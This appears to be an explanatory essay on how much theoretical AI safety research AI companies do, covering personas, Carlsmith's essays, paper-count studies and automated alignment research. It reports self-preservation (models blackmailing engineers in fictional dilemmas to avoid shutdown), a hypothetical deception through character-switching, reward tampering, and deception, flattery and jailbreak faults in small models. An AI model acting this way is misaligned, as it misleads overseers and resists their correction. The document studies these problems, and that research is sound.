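The hypothesis would be weakened if assistants behaved in ways that no person, fictional character or familiar kind of AI system would, and some already do. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Strings of gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues reply that in these cases the model is simulating the Assistant badly, like an author who can't write the character well. That is plausible for the arithmetic, but the hypothesis would be untestable if every strange behaviour could be explained this way. They accept one kind of counterexample, text that serves a purpose other than depicting the character.

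They also describe how a model could deceive without any character lying. Suppose it can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice until the Olympics come up, and then as Bob, who honestly doesn't know about them. The deception lies in the switch between characters, so someone who studied only the characters would find nothing wrong with either of them.

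More reinforcement learning would give a model more chances to develop such mechanisms, or goals that belong to no character. The evidence on how much models learn this way is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Earlier work had found features that exist only in post-trained models, though in one case they made up less than 1% of the total. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025, and the three researchers say they have not "intuitively found" that the hypothesis became less useful, though they think it could become much less useful in future.

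The hypothesis implies that if a model learns how AI systems behave from stories about killer robots, developers should give it stories in which AI behaves well. Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic has trained models on such material, and they cite outside evidence that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to pretraining data improves the finished assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) bases a training method on the same idea, out of concern that an assistant assembled from fragments of many writers might inherit values nobody chose. Some Anthropic researchers also ran their own training experiments. In May 2026, ten weeks after the persona post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up on an earlier finding that models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Marks, Olah and Hubinger were among the co-authors.

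Other conceptual work on Anthropic's alignment blog takes the same approach. *The Hot Mess of AI*, from early 2026, examines whether failing AI systems will systematically pursue the wrong goals or take actions that serve no goal. It turns this old philosophical worry into a question about how failures change with a model's intelligence and the difficulty of its task.

### Carlsmith's essays and Claude's constitution

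Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic troubled Wei Dai, writes conceptual work that includes no experiments. The dated list of his posts shows that he had published seven essays in a series on solving the alignment problem before he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The eighth came out in November 2025, around the time he changed jobs, and two more have followed. He says the essays represent only his own views, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic pays for.

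The eighth essay considers whether AI systems trained by present methods will have motives too alien to be safe. Carlsmith thinks their motives may well be alien, but that a system which reliably follows instructions needs only to behave well when it could do serious damage, not to have perfect values. The ninth is about philosophy, which he describes as the way people extend their concepts to new cases. AI systems will have to do this often and without help, for example in deciding what counts as manipulating someone. He expects that making them able to do this will be easier than getting them to do it in ways people would endorse.

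The tenth, Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, disputes the common idea that two countries racing to build superintelligence must each keep racing whatever the other does. In his example, the probability of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. On an invented scale, a future your country leads is worth 100, one the rival leads is worth 50, a shared one is worth 75, and extinction is worth 0.

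| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You race and get there first | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| You hold back | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, whether that means racing or holding back. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do, so a credible promise could change the outcome. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless. He also argues that companies should have to present safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power, and that a neutral party should decide whether they may proceed. The law requires far less than this of his employer.

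By contrast, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes Carlsmith's paid work as helping to design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Amanda Askell, also a philosopher, wrote most of the published version. Carlsmith was contributing within weeks of arriving, wrote significant parts of many sections, and had a central role in revising it. The constitution is conceptual writing that Anthropic uses in making a released model. Marks and colleagues describe it as an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, which post-training then draws out.

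## How much of the companies' published safety research is theoretical

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published some theoretical or conceptual work, but a handful of cases can't show how much of their safety research it makes up. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to measure that research by sorting 80 papers the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. A later study reused this work.

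| Category | Papers | Theoretical or conceptual work that Delaney and colleagues discuss there |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Debate |
| Interpretability | 19 | – |
| Robustness | 10 | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | – |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, Ngo's argument |
| Honest AI | 3 | Eliciting latent knowledge |
| Safety by design | 2 | Formal proofs of safety, agent foundations |
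| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | – |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | – |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents that interact with copies of themselves |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | – |

The table's categories don't separate theoretical from experimental work. Each paper has only one label, for the best fit, so a theorem about debate and an experiment with human ratings can both end up under human feedback. Safety by design, the category that sounds most like theory, has two papers, 2.5% of the total. Delaney and colleagues define it as work on possibly safer alternatives to deep learning, the method behind current language models. It includes formal proofs that a system's risk is below some threshold, but also whole brain emulation, which means building an AI system closely modelled on the human brain. Theory about systems that companies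 train with deep learning mostly belongs in other categories.

### How a paper got into the count

Delaney and colleagues included papers that came from the study period, were relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and had a strong association with one of the companies. A paper had a strong association if the company published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation.

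IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* collected papers through a manual search of the companies' websites and an automated search of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. The automated search looked for first authors at the three companies and for certain safety-related words in titles. Errors in the code left some relevant papers out of the original version. The announcement on IAPS's page for the study gave the total as 61, and the corrected version, finished on 25 September 2024, has 80. The correction seems incomplete, because the heading on interpretability gives 19 papers while the text below it attributes 12 out of 17 to Anthropic.

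An error of 19 papers is large compared with a category of two.

### Where the theory papers went

After Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the *IAPS* study on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, who knows the interpretability literature well, checked the public data and noticed that GPT-4o had labelled *Discovering Agents*, the DeepMind paper that defines agents by how they adapt, as interpretability. Delaney replied that GPT-4o's labels were only a first pass and that the paper's final label was safety by design. The study had also moved a paper on prover-verifier games, an idea related to debate, from interpretability to human feedback.

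The other safety-by-design paper may be *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Delaney and colleagues cite it as recent work relevant to the category, though they cite plenty of work there that no AI company produced. For other theory papers, the study's rules suggest what probably happened:

- *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has "AI Safety" in its title and a first author at Google DeepMind. If the search found it, it would be under human feedback.
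- Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about avoiding shutdown is probably one of the three papers on power-seeking, since the study uses it as an example.
- *Robust agents learn causal world models* also has a first author at Google DeepMind, but its title doesn't mention safety or alignment. It would have needed a search for "robust" or a link on the company's website.
- The 2022 theorem about the value of information and the 2023 paper on causality in games both had first authors at Oxford. They could count only if DeepMind's website linked to them.

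If *Discovering Agents*, the path-specific paper and the first three papers on this list all counted, they would make up 6% of the 80 papers. That is still a small share, but more than twice the share indicated by the safety-by-design label. All five papers involve Google DeepMind.

The date range also excludes a lot of work. *Agent Incentives* came out too early, in 2021, and prover-estimator debate and the theorem about general agents came out too late, in 2025. Work that never became a paper is missing too, such as the DeepMind team's threat-model posts on LessWrong and the watermark that Aaronson explained in a talk. Delaney and colleagues say that leaving out unpublished research is potentially significant. They note that a company may keep results from competitors or foreign governments, or its researchers may not want to write a paper.

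This does not prove that the study understates theory's share, because the study also missed experimental papers. Conmy estimated that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. It had also counted Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates" as papers because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable. Delaney agreed that the search had limits but declined to add individual papers by hand, because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. Conmy also thought the human-feedback category was very broad, covering almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. A broad category adds papers to the total, which makes every other category's share look smaller.

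### A prediction from incentives

Besides counting papers, Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Safety by design did badly on all three, and they expected it to remain neglected because long-term foundational work may not suit companies' shorter-term priorities. They similarly expected companies to prefer human feedback methods that work now over speculative ones such as debate.

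This closely resembles the argument that AI companies leave no room for slow mathematics, but it is an outside estimate of companies' motives and includes no evidence of a project that a manager refused or closed. Such research is also scarce outside companies. Delaney and colleagues mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which long championed agent foundations, had moved away from it because the institute doubted that the work would produce significant results in time.

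Their predictions for other categories have had mixed success. They expected multi-agent safety to stay neglected, though they noted that DeepMind was already doing relevant work their search had missed. Little more than a year later, Google DeepMind researchers published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which is entirely about groups of agents. They also expected more work on controlling untrusted systems if outsiders showed that it was promising, and Google DeepMind has since published a roadmap for it. A company can evidently take up a subject quickly after a period of publishing nothing on it, but both subjects deal with agents that companies are already building.

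### Later counts and what they leave out

There appears to be no later count of how many of the three companies' papers are theoretical. The largest later count that compares companies with universities is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini, they classified 1,178 papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They took some of the company papers from Delaney and colleagues' dataset.

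Strauss and colleagues write that corporate labs prioritise "theoretical research", by which they mean research that examines AI models in isolation rather than what happens when people use them. By that definition, testing a chatbot in a laboratory is theoretical. They criticise companies for doing too little work on deployed products, which is a separate question from how much mathematics the companies do.

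The method used by Strauss and colleagues also tends to miss the kind of theory that Google DeepMind does. For most institutions, including Google DeepMind, they counted a paper only if its title or abstract included a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "generative model". Many papers on causal influence diagrams have no reason to use any of these terms. They didn't apply this filter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which do less theory than Google DeepMind, and counted all research on those two companies' websites as generative AI research, apart from items such as product promotions.

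Lennart Finke's LessWrong post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measured something simpler, the share of each company's research that was about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page, and had a Gemini model classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

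Finke doubts that these numbers reflect how much the companies care about safety, and commenters gave further reasons for doubt. He had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety research appears. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on the natural sciences, which lowers safety's share, while all three companies keep secret most of their work on improving language models. Titles are also poor evidence of whether a paper is theoretical safety research. For example, *Robust agents learn causal world models* could easily be mistaken for capabilities research.

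Finke writes in his post that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but if it's true, the company's published papers could become a worse guide to its research. The safety team's shift towards production, which Shah and Farquhar described in 2026, would have the same effect, because a change to Gemini may not lead to a paper.

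Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a guide to who is working on what, rather than a count. It lists 13 outputs from OpenAI, 14 from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic, but labels them "some outputs", so the theoretical share of these lists would mostly reflect what the reviewers chose to include. The reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry and say they mostly captured work on problems "you can write a paper on already", so the review would tend to leave out slow research programmes that do not have results yet.

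Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* page lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among the company's safety teams, alongside groups for interpretability, amplified oversight and loss of control. So in 2025 outside reviewers still regarded the causal work as an organised effort at the company. The page doesn't show how many of the group's members the company paid, and many of the people who developed the causal theory worked elsewhere. The review also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at every large lab in its table. Even if a tenth of those safety staff were theorists, they would be fewer than one in 200 of a lab's employees.

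### What makes a paper a company's own

Much theory from AI companies has university co-authors, so its apparent quantity depends on how a study divides the credit. Delaney and colleagues looked at the first author. Strauss and colleagues gave each institution a share of the paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half an OpenAI paper. A third option is to count any paper with an author at the company. These rules give very different results for five papers that involved DeepMind or Google DeepMind:

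| Paper | Any author | First author | Share of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Agents* (2022) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
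| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **2.8** |

A company's share of a paper's authors is probably the fairest of these measures for judging whether companies employ people to do slow mathematics, although it assumes that every author did the same amount of work. The share can also change between versions of a paper. By July 2026 the debate paper had three more authors, all at universities, which cut Google DeepMind's share from two thirds to one third. Everitt was one of six authors on the paper about games, which is good evidence that DeepMind let him take part but weak evidence that it staffed the project.

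All three rules assume that the affiliations on a paper are correct. In 2022, DeepMind disputed an affiliation on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). The paper, published in *AI Magazine*, argued that a sufficiently advanced agent trained on rewards might take control of how it receives them. News coverage focused on its warning that a contest between people and such an agent could be fatal for people. Marcus Hutter was a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor at the Australian National University, and the paper listed both affiliations. His two co-authors were researchers at Oxford.

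Motherboard, Vice's technology site, ran a headline attributing the paper to a Google DeepMind researcher, and DeepMind asked for its name to be removed from the story. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, a spokesperson said that "DeepMind was not involved in this work", that the DeepMind affiliation listed in the paper was an error and that Hutter had contributed only through his university post. The spokesperson said the authors had requested a correction to the paper, but the affiliation still appeared when Vice published its article. Michael Cohen, another of the authors, separately asked Motherboard for a similar correction. DeepMind wouldn't comment on whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions.

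DeepMind's explanation is plausible, since many of its researchers hold university posts and Cohen's request supports its account. But the objection came after an alarming headline, and the subject was familiar to the company, since Hutter and Everitt had co-written the 2019 paper on reward tampering. Vice compared the episode with Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. By Vice's account, Google fired her in 2020 after demanding that she take her name off a critical paper about language models. Gebru said she "was met with laughter" when she asked whether her name could appear with a different affiliation. The two cases arose in different parts of Google, so they don't establish a common policy, but they suggest that the affiliation on a paper can depend on whether a company wants the public to associate it with the work.

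Hutter was not the first author, so under Delaney and colleagues' rule the paper would not count as DeepMind's anyway, unless DeepMind published it on its website. If credit were divided equally among the three authors, DeepMind would get a third of a paper before the correction and nothing after it.

Something similar reportedly happened in 2026 to a philosophical paper by Alexander Lerchner, a senior staff scientist at Google DeepMind. He argued that no computational system will ever become conscious, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious*. The Verge's *From ChatGPT to Gemini* reports that after 404 Media asked for comment, the DeepMind letterhead disappeared from the paper and a disclaimer about personal views moved to the top. Carlsmith makes a similar disclaimer about his essays on alignment. The essays he has published since joining Anthropic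 would be included in a count by employer but not in one based on the company's website.

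## What let the work continue and what ended it

Some theoretical projects at AI companies ended within two years, and others lasted longer. Companies rarely publish what managers asked of their researchers, so the table's fifth column instead records how closely the work was tied to current models from early on, which outsiders can observe.

| Work | Who did it | Published | Main output | Early tie to current models | Reported effect on training or release |
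|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal incentives and world models (Google DeepMind) | Staff and many university co-authors | 2019–2025, continuing in 2026 | Theorems | Weak | None |
| Interruption, reward tampering and MONA (Google DeepMind) | Staff and some university co-authors | 2016–2025, as separate projects | Theorems, later experiments | None before MONA | None |
| Debate (OpenAI) | Staff | 2018–2020 | One theorem, then experiments with people | None | None |
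| Debate (Google DeepMind) | Staff and outside co-authors | 2023–2026 | Theorems | Weak | None |
| Threat models and safety plan (Google DeepMind) | Staff | 2022–2025 | Arguments, one theorem | Moderate | Possible influence on the Frontier Safety Framework |
| Opaque serial depth (Google DeepMind) | Staff | 2026 | A definition and calculations | Strong | None |
| Watermark (OpenAI) | A visiting academic and an engineer | 2022 | An algorithm with proofs | Strong | None, because OpenAI never released it |
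| Hallucination and consensus sampling (OpenAI) | A few staff and university co-authors | 2023–2025 | Theorems | Moderate | None |
| Superposition (Anthropic) | Mostly staff | 2022–2024 | Small mathematical models and experiments | Strong | Helped assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Personas and the constitution (Anthropic) | Staff | 2025–2026 | Arguments | Strong | The constitution guides Claude's training |

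The causal work is among the longest-running research here, though its ties to current models are among the weakest. The watermark was built for GPT but was not deployed. The factors that keep a project going are apparently different from those that get it used.

### A founder's name and an outside working group

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the first incentives paper in 2019 and *Agent Incentives* in 2021. A manager would presumably hesitate to close a project with a founder's name on it. But co-authorship is only indirect evidence that Legg protected the work, and he did not co-write the world-model theorems of 2024 and 2025. A senior sponsor who can get theoretical work started may also be unable to get it into a product. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever took a personal interest in Scott Aaronson's projects, but the company still shelved the watermark.

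The causal researchers also had outside help. In late 2020, Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. FHI credited the group with four papers in its first year or so, two for the AI conference AAAI, one for a conference on multi-agent systems, and one for the philosophy journal *Synthese*. That count overstates how fast the group worked, because the reward-tampering paper had been public since 2019 and *Agent Incentives* grew out of earlier preprints.

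The arrangement suited DeepMind because universities and public funders supported many of the people who extended the theory, and the company got the results for a fraction of their cost. Conference acceptances also gave managers a sign of progress unrelated to Gemini. The causal researchers had something to show every year, though never a product, so they avoided the long stretch without results that is supposed to end slow research agendas.

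The group also made the work less dependent on any one employer. After the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind kept producing theorems. If DeepMind had lost interest instead, its Oxford collaborators could have kept publishing with one DeepMind researcher on each paper, and outsiders might not have noticed the change.

### Few people and little computing

Author lists give a rough idea of how many staff each project used. The first incentives paper and *Discovering Agents* each had four DeepMind authors. The 2022 theorem on the value of information and the 2023 paper on games each had one. The 2024 world-model theorem had two, and the 2025 one had four. Prover-estimator debate had two authors at DeepMind, OpenAI's original debate proposal had three, and two people worked on the watermark. These counts don't show how much time each person spent, which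 may have been a month or two years.

The experiments needed very little computing power by the standards of these companies. Richens and his colleagues used small random environments, and the first debate experiment used pictures of handwritten digits.

Low cost explains why nobody had to end such work better than it explains why anyone wanted it. It also makes the work fragile. When Google DeepMind stopped its research on grokking and moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, its leaders explained why in public, and both programmes were experimental. Theory at these companies has tended to fade out when people left or changed subject. OpenAI's debate researchers moved elsewhere, Aaronson's leave ended, and Evan Hubinger turned to experiments at Anthropic. No manager has to cancel a two-person project if one of the two resigns. Debate theory at Google DeepMind outlived Geoffrey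 Irving's departure because Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras were still there. (A company might also close a small theory project without telling anyone, so the absence of announced closures proves little.)

### What a tie to current methods buys

The research on superposition is the best argument for keeping theoretical work close to existing models. Anthropic's researchers started with toy networks and worked up to a commercial model, and the results at each step justified the next. The work on the constitution was put to use even more directly, because Anthropic wanted a document to train Claude with and hired people who could write one.

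The watermark and opaque serial depth show that a close tie doesn't guarantee use. In both cases the mathematics was ready, but the decision whether to use it depended on something else.

The tie also changes which questions researchers ask. The causal group turned from designing agents to interpreting their behaviour. This may be an improvement, and a team working on Gemini can use the answers sooner.

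### Two programmes that stayed outside

Some of the best-known mathematical programmes in alignment were never based in a lab. Vanessa Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and has pursued it with nonprofit support. She wants a theory of idealised agents that provides guarantees about what they will learn and achieve, under assumptions weak enough to hold in the real world. Her agenda includes infra-Bayesianism, an extension of probability theory for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the world exactly. Such an agent can believe that every second digit in a sequence is zero and hold no belief about the others. It plans for the worst case among the possibilities it hasn't ruled out.

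The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit, works on heuristic arguments. These estimate how a neural network will behave from its internal structure without proving the estimate correct. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a thousand. A heuristic argument treats the conditions as independent until someone finds a reason not to, which gives one in a million. If an analyst then finds in the weights that the first condition triggers the second 1% of the time, the estimate rises to one in 100,000. Ten thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of finding a single case. (The numbers are invented.)

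ARC wants such explanations in order to recognise when an unfamiliar input might make a model behave abnormally. Its researchers reject an algorithm if they can think of any plausible way it eventually fails, so they can dismiss most ideas without building anything. They acknowledge that they may miss methods that would work because of some structure in realistic models. Labs attract safety researchers mainly by offering access to large models and the computers to run them, which matters less to people who work this way.

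### Filtered out, happier outside, or not good enough

The simplest explanation for why such programmes stay outside the labs is that labs filter them out. Google DeepMind requires every safety researcher to be a fairly skilled engineer, which would exclude some mathematicians before anyone had considered their ideas. Anthropic has said it prefers short-term bets that it can revise. But they don't filter out all such work, since Google DeepMind employs complexity theorists to prove theorems about debate.

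Another possible explanation is that theorists prefer independence. Christiano and Irving both left labs and later started their own organisations. But this explanation is hard to separate from filtering. Irving's co-founders stayed outside labs partly because they feared urgent work would displace their research. Someone who declines a job for that reason does so freely, but in response to how labs work.

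Labs may instead have found the mathematics unpromising. The best evidence for this comes from outside the labs, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had no product to ship but still moved away from agent foundations because of its own doubts. A lab could easily have reached the same conclusion without any bias against slow work. Labs have also dropped experimental programmes that disappointed them.

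All three probably contribute, but measuring how much each does would require records of who applied, who got offers and who declined them. Even with those records, "unpromising" could mean that the ideas are bad or that they would take ten years. If time is the real objection, labs should become more interested in theory as proofs get faster, which has started to happen for proofs in general.

### Hundreds of proofs in one release

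On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

That understates the cost of a result because it leaves out the failures. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each problem took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours per family of results, which is still very cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. Famous problems cost far more. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports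 that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a machine-checked version in Lean. Writing such a version can take a lot of work. Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem, while its Lean version had to derive the theorem from first principles because nobody had yet added it to Lean's library. Theorems about AI safety might be easier to formalise, since many rest on fairly elementary mathematics. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues have already done this for one debate protocol.

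Some of the delays in safety theory were of a kind that such a model could remove. The two completeness results for the value of information each went about two decades without a correct proof. Both were already stated precisely and needed only a proof, and a theorist with such a model could try to prove dozens of such statements in a week.

Other delays would remain. A proof checker would not have caught what was missing from the recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives*, because the theorems were correct. A computer might have shown that the first prover-estimator theorem failed, but someone still had to find a definition of stability that made it true and useful. Kosoy and the Alignment Research Center spend much of their effort on problems like this, where there is no conjecture yet to give a model.

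If AI models can find proofs quickly, a company could keep a theory project going with one person instead of four. It could also decide to wait, since there is little point in paying for three years of work on a proof if next year's model will find it in an afternoon. Theorists outside the labs also have a new reason to join one, because OpenAI's staff had this model while everybody else had no release date. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a scheme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, which reduces the difference in access but doesn't eliminate it.

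### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Safety research whose results can be scored is also getting cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to fix ten faults in small open models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on a single chip and got a score.

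Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean across several tests. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't do well by neglecting a test. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified whatever its score.

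The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't known about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults where the researchers had submitted one, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

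The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people got one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. The agents also stayed close to published work. On flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one idea.

The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, meaning those that already have tests. Chen and colleagues chose them for that reason, and contrast them with supervising systems more capable than their overseers and with getting a model to report what it knows. Debate theory and the Alignment Research Center's work are meant to address those other problems. If a manager can now buy measurable progress at $4 an hour, a mathematician who produces none for three years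 looks more expensive than before. The same agents could also free people to think about problems that have no score, but only if someone decides to use the time that way.

Jan Leike of Anthropic took a hopeful view in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026. He described a gradual transition in which Claude already wrote almost all of the team's research code and had passed the team's brainstorming interview. He also thought tasks such as applying research taste might be the bottleneck.

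### Research that people can only argue about

Carlsmith explained in 2025, before he joined Anthropic, why some alignment research should be harder to automate. Developers can train an AI system to do a task well if they can tell good work from bad. Some tasks have a numerical score to improve. Most of science doesn't, but experiments and proofs eventually settle arguments there. In what he calls conceptual research, such as the early work on debate and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, people can only think and argue. The record of philosophy and futurism suggests that they often fail to agree.

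On Carlsmith's account, only part of a slow mathematical agenda is easy to automate. He thinks people are fairly good at checking mathematics, so proofs are among the easier things to hand over. But such agendas usually start by making alignment concepts more precise, which he counts as conceptual work and therefore harder to automate.

He offers several replies to his own argument. To him, current models already seem better at philosophy than most clever undergraduates. Conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, which could make it faster to automate. Businesses also need AI systems that can judge product designs and strategies, so they will pay to solve much of the same problem. He thinks automated experimenters could test ways of supervising AI systems on a huge scale, then apply the best methods to conceptual work.

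One could also object that the division is too neat, because experiments need conceptual thinking. Google DeepMind's researchers had to suspect that ambiguous instructions caused a model's apparent self-preservation before they could test that explanation. Carlsmith can accept this, since he cares about how people check a result, not how somebody thought of it. Omission is a harder problem, because a person can usually tell whether an AI system is right about a gap it points out in a threat model, but has nothing to check if the system reports no gaps.

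Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried than Carlsmith. All four authors, including Irving, were at the UK's AI Security Institute. They agree that proofs are easy to judge, but argue that even experimental research is full of decisions that people judge badly, such as what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers would leave mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Physicists could abandon the aether when experiments contradicted it, but a company that wrongly concludes a superintelligent system is safe may not get to correct the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the same institute, adds that capabilities research has more tasks where people can safely try something and see what happens, so it may speed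 up more than alignment research.

Combining results is a problem even when each one is sound. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions.

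Bowkis and colleagues think agents will therefore need training on tasks that people can't judge reliably, and that better supervision is one of two ways to provide it. Debate is an obvious candidate for better supervision, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing versions may fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. A company that hopes to automate its alignment research may have to solve that theoretical problem first.
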